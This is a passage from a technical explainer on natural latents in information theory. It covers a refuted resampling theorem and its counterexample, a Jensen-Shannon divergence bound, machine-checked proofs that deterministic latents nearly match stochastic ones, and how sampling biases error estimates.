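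3. **Add up the distances.** Go from P(Λ|Y) to P(Λ|X,Y), then to P(Λ|X), then to P(Λ′|X). The assumptions limit the first two legs to √(ε/2) on average. The third leg is the first one averaged over Y, and averaging can't lengthen it. The whole path is at most 3√(ε/2), and doubling its square gives 9ε.

Wentworth and Lorell also ran a search that maximized I(Y;Λ′|X) for a given sum of the two original errors. The highest ratio of I(Y;Λ′|X) to that sum they could read off the plot was about 4, from an error of 0.02 at a sum of 0.005. The sum is at most 2ε, so this suggested a bound of 8ε. But in the worst cases one original error was five to ten times the other, so they expected the true bound to be about 4ε. When they included the mediation error in the sum, the highest ratio was about 1.

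### Breaking the bound

Harwood and Gillen wanted to improve the constants in the proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which begins with this resampling step. They estimate that they had worked on it for about 20 hours when they found the flaw. They were looking for numerical support for a tighter bound, but their code kept returning distributions that violated the existing one.

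The obvious explanation was rounding. According to the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, someone spent a full day trying to trace the supposed bug because they had checked the proof carefully and believed every step. The distributions were also hard for standard arithmetic to handle, because almost all the probability was on a single outcome and the errors came from the small remainder. Double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, so a computer stores 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ as exactly 1.

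They then repeated the calculation in SymPy, a Python library that can work to any chosen precision. The violation remained, and the new error was more than ten times the larger of the two original errors. Wentworth and Lorell replied that their own search had produced qualitatively similar cases, which they had taken for numerical error. SymPy occasionally dropped precision without warning and gave Harwood and Gillen some badly wrong KL divergences, so they eventually switched to Mathematica.

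A looser bound, such as 20ε, could still hold after a single violation. Wentworth and Lorell ruled this out by modifying the code to let one parameter, r, grow. Their calculation uses eight probabilities, one for each combination of three binary variables. The following arrangement reproduces their result.

| Observables | Λ = 0 | Λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0, Y = 0 | a | a |
| X = 0, Y = 1 | c | c |
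| X = 1, Y = 0 | rb | b |
| X = 1, Y = 1 | d | c |

Here a is 1/4, b and c are tiny, and d is whatever remains, which is close to 1/2. X and Y almost always agree. When both are 0, Λ is a fair coin, and when both are 1, Λ is almost certainly 0. If b = 10c and c shrinks towards zero, the ratio of I(Y;Λ′|X) to the sum of the two original errors approaches

5(r + 1)/11.

Since r can be as large as we like, no constant works.

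For example, when r = 99, b = 10⁻²⁰ and c = 10⁻²¹, the errors in units of 10⁻¹⁸ bits are as follows.

| | Λ | Λ′ |
|---|---|---|
| What X adds once Y is known | 0.985 | 0 |
| What Y adds once X is known | 0.583 | 29.6 |

The new error is 30 times the larger original error, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 9 times. It is about 19 times the sum of the original errors, and this ratio would approach 45 if b and c kept shrinking.

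Nearly all of the increase comes from the row X = 1, Y = 0, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who sees only that X = 1 assumes that Y = 1 and therefore expects Λ to be 0. The original Λ is 0 in 99% of the cases in this row, but Λ′ is drawn from P(Λ|Y = 0), which is a fair coin, so half the time it takes the value that the observer considered almost impossible. The log ratio for that outcome is about 59 bits both before and after resampling, but resampling raises the outcome's probability from 10⁻²⁰ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying each probability by 59 bits gives 0.59 and 29.5 in the table's units, which account for almost all of the two errors in the bottom row.

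### Why the first search missed it

The ratio has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly as the probabilities shrink. Suppose b and c are so small that we can ignore them, and let m be the total probability of the row X = 1, Y = 0. The new error is then approximately

½ log₂(e/m) − 1

times the original one, where e is 2.718. The ratio reaches 4 when m is about 0.003. It doesn't reach 9 until m is below about three in a million. Even with the values in Wentworth and Lorell's modified code, where r is 20 million and b is 10⁻⁹⁰, the table above gives a ratio of only about 137.

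An optimizer that starts from ordinary random distributions is unlikely to get that far, because gradient steps are smallest for the rare cells it most needs to change. By the first step of the proof, any ratio found at one level of error also exists at every smaller level, so the highest attainable ratio never falls as the error shrinks. Rounding also distorts the results most when the error is small. The value of 4 at a total error of 0.005 was therefore a lower bound on the constant, and the cases that would have raised it looked like numerical noise.

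This family doesn't show whether the bound would hold with the mediation error added to the right-hand side, because X and Y share about 0.69 bits given Λ. Harwood and Gillen also attacked that version, first finding an example in which the new error was more than 9.77 times the largest of the three original errors, or 3.39 times their sum, and then one in which the ratio goes to infinity. The previous section's warning light is another such example, since its copy latent has no mediation error.

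### The flaw in the proof

Gillen had commented on the August post that the scaling step felt like magic and made him suspicious. The step is correct, but it doesn't justify the second-order approximation that follows. That approximation requires Q/P to be close to 1 for each outcome that matters, and a small difference between P and Q doesn't guarantee this. Scaling multiplies both probabilities of an outcome by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratio.

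Harwood and Gillen illustrated this with a binary variable that equals 0 with probability zp under P and zq under Q. As z goes to zero, the two distributions converge. But for small z, the divergence in nats is

D(P‖Q) ≈ z[p ln(p/q) + q − p],

while the approximation gives 2z(√p − √q)². Both are proportional to z, so making z smaller doesn't bring them any closer together in relative terms. If q is a hundredth of p, the true divergence is 2.2 times the approximation. If q is a ten-thousandth of p, it is 4.2 times.

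Wentworth and Lorell first responded that the problem might not be fatal, because the expansion multiplies each higher-order term by a probability that goes to zero. This is true, but the main term goes to zero at the same rate. After working through the code and the mathematics, they accepted the objection, and soon put the chance of a fundamental flaw in "a pretty big chunk" of their theory at over 80%.

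A later commenter gave a less technical explanation. KL divergence weights its log ratios by the first of the two distributions. The theorem's assumptions use weights from the original joint distribution of X, Y and Λ, while its conclusion uses the weights after resampling. An outcome that was very rare originally can have an enormous log ratio and still add almost nothing to the divergence. If resampling makes that outcome more common, its contribution grows in proportion, by a factor of 50 in the example.

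### Chainability

Wentworth and Lorell then looked for a weaker statement that would hold under KL divergence. We can force any joint distribution to meet one of the natural latent conditions. For example, replacing P(Λ|X,Y) with P(Λ|Y) forces it to meet the redundancy condition for Y. They conjectured that if we force a distribution to meet one condition and then force the result to meet another, the final distribution's divergence from the original is at most a small multiple of the sum of the two separate errors. They called this property chainability.

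They first stated it for one redundancy condition followed by mediation, and a quick numerical test suggested that the multiple could be 1. Lorell then found numerical counterexamples to the most general version, which covered conditions described by arbitrary graphs. The cases needed for natural latents still passed the numerical tests.

They first planned a geometric proof. If forcing never increases the distance between two distributions, chainability follows from the triangle inequality. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so they needed a true distance that agreed with KL divergence at P, and they had trouble finding one. After discussing the problem with a language model, they had a direct proof for the two redundancy conditions that doesn't need such a distance.

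To state it, define three distributions in addition to P:

- S = P(X,Y)P(Λ|Y), which is the distribution after resampling from Y.
- Q = P(X,Y)P(Λ|X), which meets the other redundancy condition.
- T = P(X,Y)P(Λ′|X), which comes from forcing S to meet that other condition as well.

The theorem is

D(P‖T) ≤ D(P‖S) + D(P‖Q).

The proof first splits D(P‖T) into D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖T). The split is exact because the log ratio of Q to T depends only on X and Λ, and P and Q give those two variables the same joint distribution. The proof then shows that D(Q‖T) is at most D(P‖S). This holds because, for each value of X, the encoders of Q and T are the encoders of P and S averaged over Y with the same weights, and such averaging can't increase the KL divergence.

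This closely resembles the false theorem because the right-hand side is the sum of the two original redundancy errors, but it bounds D(P‖T), while the redundancy error of Λ′ is D(S‖T). In the numerical example, D(P‖T) is 1.23 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits, below the limit of 1.57 × 10⁻¹⁸, while D(S‖T) is 29.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. Chainability ensures that T remains a good description of data drawn from P, but someone using Λ′ will have data drawn from S, which T may describe badly.

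### A bound under Jensen-Shannon divergence

On October 31, 2025, about two weeks after learning of the error, Lorell published a theorem that does hold, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average:

JS(U‖V) = ½D(U‖W) + ½D(V‖W), where W = ½(U + V).

Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether a sample comes from U or from V. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between U and V is the information the sample gives about the coin flip, so it can't exceed one bit. The divergence is symmetric, and its square root is a metric, so the square root satisfies the triangle inequality.

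Let ε1 be the Jensen-Shannon redundancy error for the observable from which we redraw the latent. Let ε2 be the error for the other observable, and ε_med the mediation error, all measured before the redrawing. Afterwards, the first redundancy error is zero and the other two errors satisfy

new redundancy error ≤ (2√ε1 + √ε2)²,

new mediation error ≤ (2√ε1 + √ε_med)².

Both are at most 5(ε1 + ε2 + ε_med). The August theorem didn't cover mediation at all.

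The argument follows the same path as the failed proof, but uses a distance that doesn't depend on an approximation. For the distributions from the previous subsection, where the redrawing is from Y, the new redundancy error is the squared distance from S to T. The distance from S to P is √ε1, because ε1 measures exactly that difference, and the distance from P to Q is √ε2. The distance from Q to T is at most √ε1, since it compares averages of P and S. The distance from S to T is therefore at most 2√ε1 + √ε2.

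For mediation, the path again starts with the step from S to P, which contributes √ε1. The step from P to its factored form, P(Λ)P(X|Λ)P(Y|Λ), adds √ε_med. The last step goes to the corresponding factored form of S. The two factored forms differ only in how one observable depends on the latent, and discarding the other observable can't make P and S easier to tell apart, so this step adds at most another √ε1.

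Here is the earlier counterexample measured both ways, again in units of 10⁻¹⁸ bits.

| Redundancy error | KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| Λ, recovered from Y | 0.985 | 0.279 |
| Λ, recovered from X | 0.583 | 0.009 |
| Λ′, recovered from X | 29.6 | 0.555 |

Resampling doubles the larger Jensen-Shannon error, and the result is well below the theorem's limit of 1.32. The 59-bit log ratio has almost no effect because Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the resampled distribution with an average that includes it. No probability can be more than twice that average, so no log ratio can exceed 1 bit.

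Lorell tested the bounds numerically on systems of three binary variables, using random distributions and a simple gradient ascent that searched for violations, and found none. A commenter had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write a separate search, which also found no violation, though the commenter said they had not read the code. That program raised every probability to at least 10⁻¹⁰, so it could not have reached a table like the one above. These checks are mainly useful for catching algebra mistakes. The August theorem had passed a similar search, so the reason to trust this theorem is its proof.

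### Which divergence to use

Lorell was not sure whether to switch all the theory to the new measure. KL divergence is fundamental to information theory, and he and Wentworth had strong intuitions about it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence looked somewhat ad hoc by comparison, and he wanted a better reason to choose an error measure than that it made a proof work.

The commenters who defended KL divergence argued from its interpretation. One objected to asking for symmetry, because the true distribution and the false one used to model it have different roles, so anyone who wants a symmetric measure probably needs another tool. Another argued that the inefficiency of using the wrong model is what matters for natural abstraction, since minds should prefer models that let them predict and compress their environment efficiently. A third asked how this interpretation applies to subjective probabilities,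 where neither distribution is the true one.

That question is especially awkward for redundancy errors because an agent chooses the encoder, even if P(X,Y) describes the world. Replacing Λ with Λ′ changes the "true" joint distribution, which is how the resampling theorem failed.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* had already raised doubts by presenting pairs of distributions with a small KL divergence between them but very different natural latents. It considers the response that a small KL divergence doesn't make two distributions close in the relevant sense, and that the theory needs another kind of approximation, but notes that KL divergence is a principled measure that fits naturally with the rest of information theory.

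Wentworth and Lorell briefly considered a third option, summing over the latent before computing the KL divergence, so that errors would count only if they affected predictions about the observables. Replies in the thread pointed out that this makes the redundancy conditions trivial, because P(X,Y)P(Λ|Y) always gives the correct distribution for X and Y, and that the mediation error can vanish even when the latent doesn't mediate at all. In the earlier example of two independent fair bits and a latent that records whether they are equal, the mediation factorization gives the correct distribution for X and Y once we sum over Λ, but an agent who learns Λ and still treats X and Y as independent misses a full bit of information.

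The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is never larger than the KL divergence, so a latent with small KL errors also has small Jensen-Shannon errors, and by Lorell's theorem these stay small after resampling. But small Jensen-Shannon errors don't guarantee small KL errors. In the example, the Jensen-Shannon error of Λ′ is 0.555 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits and its KL error is 53 times as large, and rarer outcomes would widen the gap.

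The translation guarantee between agents is a bound in terms of KL errors. Jensen-Shannon errors can't be put into that bound, so KL divergence is still the better loss for a search that aims at the guarantee. When the table is known, the search also doesn't need a resampling theorem, because it can compute the KL errors of Λ′ directly and discard Λ′ if they are too large. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is more useful in proofs that alter a latent several times and must control the errors at each step.

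## How much is lost by requiring a deterministic latent

Minimizing the total stochastic error usually produces a noisy latent, but the translation guarantee requires a latent that each observable nearly determines. A low stochastic error therefore helps with translation only if a comparably good deterministic latent also exists.

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does, with both allowed to be approximate. The proof had to bound the deterministic latent's error by an amount that shrinks to zero with the stochastic latent's error, and the bound had to hold for errors of every size, not only very small ones. A counterexample could earn part of the money, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out anything like the conjecture. They wanted the uniqueness that *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural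 Latents* lists as the extra property of deterministic latents. A proof would also let them drop stochastic latents from their paper without losing generality.

If a deterministic latent carried exactly as much information as the stochastic one about X, about Y and about the pair, its three errors would also be the same, by the formulas in the section on the loss. No such latent exists for two fair bits that disagree 11% of the time, because the best deterministic error is 1.82 times the best stochastic one. The bounty question was therefore how much a deterministic latent's three amounts of information might have to differ from the stochastic one's.

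### The proof of August 2025

Four months later, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a three-step proof that if a stochastic latent's three errors were each at most ε, some deterministic latent would have errors of at most 9ε.

1. **Resample.** Redraw Λ from Y, which makes I(X;Λ|Y) zero. The theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* was supposed to keep the other redundancy error below 9ε. It was also supposed to control mediation, because keeping Y and Λ and redrawing X from Y produces the same joint distribution. In that version, X plays the part of the latent and the mediation error becomes a redundancy error.
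2. **Improve.** Choose a Pareto-optimal latent that is at least as good on all three errors. The error that was zero stays zero.
3. **Merge.** Combine values of this latent until it is a function of Y.

The third step uses Lagrange multipliers to require the encoder's probabilities to be nonnegative and sum to 1 in each cell. The resulting condition is that, at an optimum, every latent value the encoder uses in a cell has the same local cost r(x,y,λ) from the section on the loss. Otherwise, moving probability to a value with a lower local cost would reduce the loss.

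When X adds nothing beyond Y, P(λ|x,y) equals P(λ|y), and the cost simplifies to

r = c·log₂[P(λ|y)/P(λ)] − (a + c)·log₂ P(x|λ) + terms without λ.

Now take two latent values, λ1 and λ2, that can both occur with the same y. Setting their costs equal gives

(a + c)·log₂[P(x|λ1)/P(x|λ2)] = c·log₂[P(λ1|y)P(λ2) / (P(λ2|y)P(λ1))].

The left side doesn't involve y and the right side doesn't involve x. The proof assumes that no cell of the table has zero probability, so the equation holds for every x, and the left side must be constant. Two distributions over X that differ only by a constant factor are identical, because each sums to 1. So λ1 and λ2 imply the same distribution for X.

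Merging the overlapping latent values doesn't increase the errors. For a latent that depends only on Y, the mediation error is I(X;Y) − I(X;Λ), which doesn't change when the merged values give the same distribution over X. The remaining redundancy error can't rise, because merging only discards information about Λ. Once all the overlapping values are merged, each y has a single latent value, so Λ is a function of Y. H(Λ|X,Y) is then zero, and H(Λ|X) equals the stochastic error I(Y;Λ|X). The merged latent's deterministic errors are therefore no larger than the stochastic errors before the merge.

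Wentworth and Lorell called this "a big and very welcome surprise". According to the comments on the post, they found it by simplifying the optimality conditions and noticing how much cancelled if one redundancy error was zero. At the time, they wrongly believed they had already proved that nothing was lost by assuming this.

### What failed and what survives

Harwood and Gillen refuted the theorem behind the first step, so nothing guarantees that the second step starts from a good latent.

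The algebra in the third step is correct for any latent that minimizes the weighted loss with finite, positive weights. However, the proof applies it to every Pareto-optimal latent with one redundancy error of exactly zero, and such a latent need not minimize such a loss. For example, suppose X and Y are fair bits that disagree 11% of the time, and Λ is a copy of Y that is wrong 10% of the time. Then I(X;Λ|Y) is zero, I(Y;Λ|X) is 0.228 bits and the mediation error is 0.197 bits. This latent is Pareto-optimal by Mrs. Gerber's lemma, a standard inequality for noisy bits. Both values of Λ can occur with the same y, but they imply different distributions for X. Merging them produces the constant latent and raises the mediation error to 0.5 bits.

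No finite weight on I(X;Λ|Y) would make a search stop at this latent. Making Λ depend slightly on X as well raises that error only in proportion to the square of the change, while the weighted sum of the other two errors falls in direct proportion to the change. On a table with no zeros, the merging argument applies only to latents that merge into the constant one, because adding a little noise to any other function of Y lowers its weighted loss. So repairing the resampling theorem would not have been enough to fix the proof.

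This fits Wentworth and Lorell's own experiments. In the comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they say that numerically optimized latents often lacked the structure the proof relied on. Some had it, but Wentworth and Lorell noticed only once they knew to look for it.

Harwood and Gillen spent part of the following months trying to prove the conjecture another way. One plan was to show that the best stochastic error is always at least some fixed fraction of the error of the constant latent or the better copy latent. A commenter pointed out that this fails for observables that share exactly half their bits, like those in the section on the loss, so a general proof has to involve other deterministic latents. In January 2026 Harwood and Gillen guessed that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in the next year or two.

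### The machine-checked proof

It took seven months. On August 11, 2026, Lorell published a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. He had spent about a month trying different ways of getting language models to formalize and prove the result. The theorem says that there is a universal constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some function f(X,Y) satisfies

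total deterministic error of f ≤ C × total stochastic error of Λ

for every latent Λ. Lorell's proof gave C = 1771.

Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intended. Another researcher had independently formalized the conjecture without AI. Lorell's proof established that version too, with a little extra code to connect the two sets of definitions.

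Contributors, working largely through AI models, quickly lowered the constant C. They published Lean proofs with constants of 698, 517 and 96, and then a single rewritten proof that C can be below 7. For binary observables, a separate Lean proof establishes a factor of 2, not far above the 1.82 that Harwood and Gillen measured.

The lower bound rose as well. Lorell had expected the best possible constant to be about 1.838, a number that kept appearing in numerical tests. Others soon proved that it is at least 1.948, then 1.96, and finally more than 2. The last proof checks an explicit distribution built on a circle of 30 points, using exact fractions and interval arithmetic, which bounds the rounding error. The best possible constant therefore lies between 2 and 7.

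There is also a Lean proof for more than two observables, with a constant that depends on their number. One contributor credits the proof mainly to OpenAI's GPT 5.6. It first covered only weak redundancy, and the contributor then extended it to strong redundancy and every requirement in between.

### Where a factor of 2 comes from

The coin example shows why the ratio can reach about 2 for a latent that varies continuously. With 1000 flips in each batch, the difference between the two batches' frequencies of heads is roughly normal, with a standard deviation σ of about 0.022 for a nearly fair coin.

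For a stochastic latent, average the two frequencies and add normal noise with variance tσ². The total stochastic error is then approximately

2 log₂(t + 1/4) − 1.5 log₂ t.

Setting t = 1/4 amounts to drawing the bias from its posterior distribution, and the formula gives 1 bit, as in the earlier calculation. The total is lowest at t = 3/4, where it is 0.62 bits. The extra noise leaves some dependence between the batches but makes the latent much easier to recover from either one.

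The natural deterministic latent divides the scale of frequencies into intervals and records which one contains the first batch's frequency. For any function of X, the total deterministic error is I(X;Y) − H(Λ) + 2H(Λ|Y). If each interval has width wσ, this comes to approximately

log₂ w − 2.05 + 5.21/w.

Wide intervals leave too much dependence between the batches within each interval, but narrow ones put too many batches near a boundary, where the second batch doesn't determine which side the first one fell on. The best width is about 3.6σ, which is 0.08 for a nearly fair coin. This gives about 19 intervals, with narrower ones towards the ends. The total error is 1.25 bits, almost exactly twice the noisy latent's 0.62 bits.

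This calculation doesn't rule out a better deterministic latent, but it suggests why a circle is a good test case. The boundaries have to go somewhere, every position is equally bad, and there are no ends where a boundary could be avoided. A 3×3 table is too small to contain anything similar, which may be why Harwood and Gillen's searches stayed below 1.82.

### Why the theorem adds the errors together

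One contributor disliked bounding the sum of the errors and wanted to control them separately. The stricter version would require the deterministic latent to have no more mediation error than the stochastic one, and would bound its redundancy errors by a multiple of the stochastic one's. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 found a simple counterexample to this.

Let X and Y be fair bits that disagree 11% of the time, so that I(X;Y) and H(X|Y) are both 0.5 bits. With probability p, the latent reveals X. Otherwise it shows a blank, which reveals nothing. Its errors are

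- mediation error: (1 − p) × 0.5 bits,
- redundancy errors, summed: p × 0.5 bits.

For p = 0.01, the stochastic latent has a mediation error of 0.495 bits and redundancy errors of 0.005 bits. The constant latent has a mediation error of 0.5 bits, which exceeds the 0.495-bit cap by 0.005 bits. By the ring argument for binary tables, every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.5 bits, 100 times those of the stochastic latent. In general this ratio is 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches 0.

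In the same example, requiring a deterministic latent loses nothing if we minimize the sum of the errors. The stochastic total is 0.5 bits for every value of p, and the constant latent matches it. The blank latent is a random mixture of the constant latent and a copy of X, so its total is an average of theirs and can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Deterministic latents can't be mixed this way, so an exact cap on an error can be slightly too low for the nearest deterministic latent to meet.

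Relaxing the cap slightly removes the problem in this example. If the deterministic latent may exceed the cap by 0.05 bits, the constant latent qualifies whenever p is at most 0.1, and the ratio stays below 10. If the deterministic latent may have twice the stochastic latent's mediation error, the ratio never exceeds 2. The contributor accepted the counterexample and began looking for a weaker version of the claim that might be true.

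The sum theorem also gives a bound when the errors are weighted unequally. Suppose the mediation error counts w times as much as the redundancy errors. The deterministic latent from the theorem is within a factor of C·w of the best stochastic latent if w is above 1, and within C/w if w is below 1. With C = 7 and w = 10, the factor is 70. Nobody has yet shown whether one constant works for all weights.

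### What the constants promise

The size of C matters a great deal when a search has found a small stochastic loss. The table gives the guarantee for a loss of 0.01 bits, and the loss a search would have to reach to guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error of 0.1 bits.

| C | Guaranteed deterministic total for a stochastic loss of 0.01 | Stochastic loss needed to guarantee 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
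| 1771 | 17.7 bits | 0.00006 bits |
| 96 | 0.96 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 7 | 0.07 bits | 0.014 bits |
| 2 | 0.02 bits | 0.05 bits |

The last row is slightly better than any universal guarantee can be. With C = 96, the result is uninformative for binary observables, which always have a trivial latent with an error of at most half a bit. It is informative for larger observables, such as two that share 20 bits and each have at least 20 more of their own. With C = 7, the guarantee is useful for small tables too. If another agent's latent mediates exactly between X and Y, it must determine the guaranteed deterministic latent to within 0.07 bits.

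Even a factor of 7 is too large to be useful for the coin. It gives a bound of about 4.4 bits (7 × 0.62), but the constant latent already achieves 3.9. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a latent as good as the 1.25-bit interval latent exists.

The bounty concerned the largest single error, for which the guaranteed factor is 3C, which gives a bound of 21ε when C is 7. This settles the qualitative question, but the bound is looser than the 2ε or 3ε hoped for in the bounty.

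The theorem also gives a lower bound on the total error of any stochastic latent. For a small table, a computer can find the bound by checking every deterministic latent and dividing the lowest total error by C. For the two bits that disagree 11% of the time, the binary factor of 2 gives a lower bound of 0.25 bits, and the true minimum is 0.275 bits.

As first published, the proof gives no usable procedure for building the deterministic latent. Lorell did not write the proof out in prose, calling it "not suitable for even impolite human company", and said he would very much like a constructive version. The August 2025 proof had the same limitation, since it only asserted that a suitable Pareto-optimal latent existed.

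A recipe for a deterministic latent is hard to guess because the best one can change abruptly when the distribution changes slightly. In the bounty discussion, one commenter considered two flips of a coin whose chance of heads is either k or 1 − k. The label identifying the coin has a smaller maximum error than the constant latent when k is below about 0.08, and a larger one just above that. The commenter tried several general constructions, but none switched between the two latents at the right point. For small tables, checking every partition removes the need for a recipe. For larger ones, a good stochastic latent guarantees that a deterministic one exists within a factor of 7, but finding it still requires a search.

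## Learning from samples instead of a known distribution

Every search described so far starts from the full joint distribution of the observables, but a researcher usually has only samples. Replacing the distribution with a table of observed frequencies can fail completely. Suppose we take 1000 coins with unknown biases and record two batches of 1000 flips from each. Almost every batch is unique, so nearly every first batch appears in the table with exactly one second batch, and each batch seems to determine the other. A copy latent therefore has an error close to zero in this table, although its error under the true distribution is more than 700 bits. The search would return a natural latent carrying about 10 bits, which only encode the coin's position in the list.

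To do better, a search needs an encoder that can't simply memorize the list, and error estimates that hold up with limited data.

### A network that outputs the latent

In a comment on an early post about natural abstraction, a reader proposed using a neural network as the encoder. The network would take in the observables, such as pictures of cats or configurations of an Ising model (a grid of magnetic spins that physicists understand well), and output Λ. The loss would be the mediation error plus a penalty on the information Λ carries about the observables. For two observables and a penalty weight β, this is

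loss = I(X;Y|Λ) + β·I(X,Y;Λ).

One could then check whether the learned latents match those that scientists or other networks use for the same system. Nobody appears to have published results from this exact proposal.

The loss has no redundancy term, but the information penalty turns out to do the same job. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a July 2026 post, derives a sum rule that holds for every latent and every distribution:

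I(X;Λ|Y) + I(Y;Λ|X) = I(X,Y;Λ) + I(X;Y|Λ) − I(X;Y).

Using this to replace I(X,Y;Λ) in the loss gives

loss = (1 − β)·I(X;Y|Λ) + β·[I(X;Λ|Y) + I(Y;Λ|X)] + β·I(X;Y).

The last term is the same for every latent, so for β between 0 and 1 this is the weighted sum of the three errors. Setting β to 1/2 weights them equally. If β is 1 or more, no latent does better than the constant one.

The same algebra works for n observables. The mediation error gets a weight of 1 − β/(n − 1), and each strong redundancy error gets a weight of β/(n − 1). For a picture with 784 pixels and β = 1, the loss is roughly the mediation error plus the average strong redundancy error. This redundancy requirement is hard to meet because one pixel contains very little information about most things in a picture, which is another reason to group observables into a few large chunks.

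The commenter was more worried about the amount of computation. The distributions in the loss depend on all the data, so each evaluation of the loss would need a pass through the whole dataset. The commenter thought this was feasible for small problems and expected random subsets of the data to be enough for larger ones.

### Similar losses in published work

The most closely related method is CorEx (Correlation Explanation), which looks for latents that minimize the mediation error, as a commenter pointed out on the June 2026 post *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"*. In *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) sort the observables into groups and find a latent for each. Limiting the number of values a latent can take stops it from copying the data. The method guarantees only a local optimum.

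CorEx recovered known groups in real data. From about 10,000 people's answers to a 50-question personality survey, it sorted the questions into five groups that exactly matched the five traits the survey was designed to measure. The other clustering methods did not, even though they were told how many groups to find. In DNA data from 952 people, one of CorEx's latents perfectly identified the people from Oceania.

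CorEx doesn't test for strong redundancy, though. In one of the paper's synthetic experiments, each hidden bit has c observables, and each observable shows the bit with probability 2/c and is otherwise blank. With 16 observables and a fair hidden bit, the weak redundancy error is 0.017 bits and the strong redundancy error is 0.76 bits. CorEx recovered hidden bits like these perfectly, even though a single observable is usually blank and then gives no information about its hidden bit.

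Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2018), in *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation*, extended CorEx to neural networks and found that its objective leads to the loss of a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE trains an encoder together with a decoder, which reconstructs the observables from the latent. Its loss is the reconstruction cost plus the KL divergence from the encoder's output to a fixed distribution over latents. Suppose the decoder predicts each observable separately, and the KL term has a weight b. Then, with X standing for all the observables together,

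VAE loss ≥ H(X) + mediation error + (b − 1)·I(X;Λ).

H(X) doesn't depend on the latent, so minimizing the VAE loss lowers an upper bound on the commenter's loss, with β = b − 1. The standard VAE has b = 1, so β = 0 and only the mediation error is penalized. The β-VAE, a common variant, uses a larger b. For two observables, b = 1.5 would weight the three errors equally.

This form also replaces the quantities that required the whole dataset with the decoder and the fixed distribution. The loss is then an ordinary average over examples, so a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. However, the loss is only an upper bound on the error, and the bound is loose if the decoder is poor. The decoder must also predict the observables separately. As Gao and colleagues note, a decoder that can model the dependence among pixels by itself tends to ignore the latent.

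A two-layer version was trained on handwritten digits without labels. Its top variable, which could take ten values, identified the digit with 85% accuracy. Another model, trained on photographs of faces, used half the usual weight on the KL term for five of its 2048 latent dimensions. Those five came to represent skin color, head direction, smiling, hair and lighting, while the most informative dimensions of an ordinary VAE mixed such features together. A search for natural latents needs the opposite adjustment, though, because halving the weight rewards information instead of penalizing it.

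Other networks target the classical measures of shared information more directly. The variational Wyner model in *Learning with Succinct Common Representation Based on Wyner's Common Information* (2019) learns a compact shared representation of two observables and uses it to generate samples. *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (De Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) presents an image compressor whose three channels separate the information that several vision tasks share from the information that each task needs alone.

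Gaussian data would make a good test for any of these methods, because the best possible errors are known exactly. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* shows that if X and Y have correlation ρ, and a latent leaves as much dependence between them as a correlation of r would, the larger redundancy error is at least

½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)],

and a suitable latent achieves this for both observables. For ρ = 0.9, the lowest total stochastic error is therefore 0.55 bits, compared with 1.20 for the constant latent. A network trained on samples from this distribution should get close to 0.55, and an estimate well below that would reveal a fault in the measurement.

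### Why counting overstates the errors

Suppose X and Y really are independent given Λ, and someone estimates I(X;Y|Λ) by counting how often each combination of values occurs in N samples. By chance, some combinations occur slightly too often and others not often enough, and the estimate treats this unevenness as dependence. Mutual information can't be negative, so these errors don't average out. If |X| is the number of values X can take, the average estimate is about

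|Λ|(|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

This comes from the standard likelihood-ratio test for independence. Multiplying the estimate by 2N ln 2 gives the test statistic, which has approximately a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the numerator above.

For two ten-valued observables and a binary latent, the numerator is 162. A perfect mediator would then appear to have the following errors.

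| Samples | Apparent mediation error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.17 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.12 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.012 bits |

With 100 values per observable, it would take about 1.4 million samples to bring the apparent error down to 0.01 bits.

The same bias affects training on small batches. Averaging over many batches of 100 doesn't remove it, because each batch's estimate is too high by 1.17 bits on average. The bias also depends on the encoder. For a constant latent it is only 0.58 bits, so using a second latent value adds another 0.58 bits of bias, which pushes the optimizer towards the constant latent.

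The optimizer can avoid most of this by using the encoder's probabilities directly, instead of drawing a value of Λ for each sample and counting the results. As before, the mediation error is

I(X;Y) + I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Λ) − I(Y;Λ).

Only I(X;Y) needs the full table of X and Y, and it is the same for every latent, so it can't affect which latent has the lowest error. The encoder's outputs on the samples are enough to estimate I(X,Y;Λ) with very little bias. The last two terms, I(X;Λ) and I(Y;Λ), need tables of only 20 cells each, but in a batch of 100 samples each estimate can still be about 0.065 bits too high. Because these terms are subtracted, informative latents now look slightly better than they are. Each term counts twice in the total stochastic error, so its estimate can be as much as 0.26 bits too low.

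### Fitting the noise

The bias formula applies to a latent chosen before seeing the data. A search picks the latent that does best on the sample, which is partly luck, so that latent's measured errors tend to be too low.

For a constant latent, this becomes a problem at the earlier stability threshold, a maximal correlation of 1/2 between X and Y. For the commenter's loss, the threshold is β.

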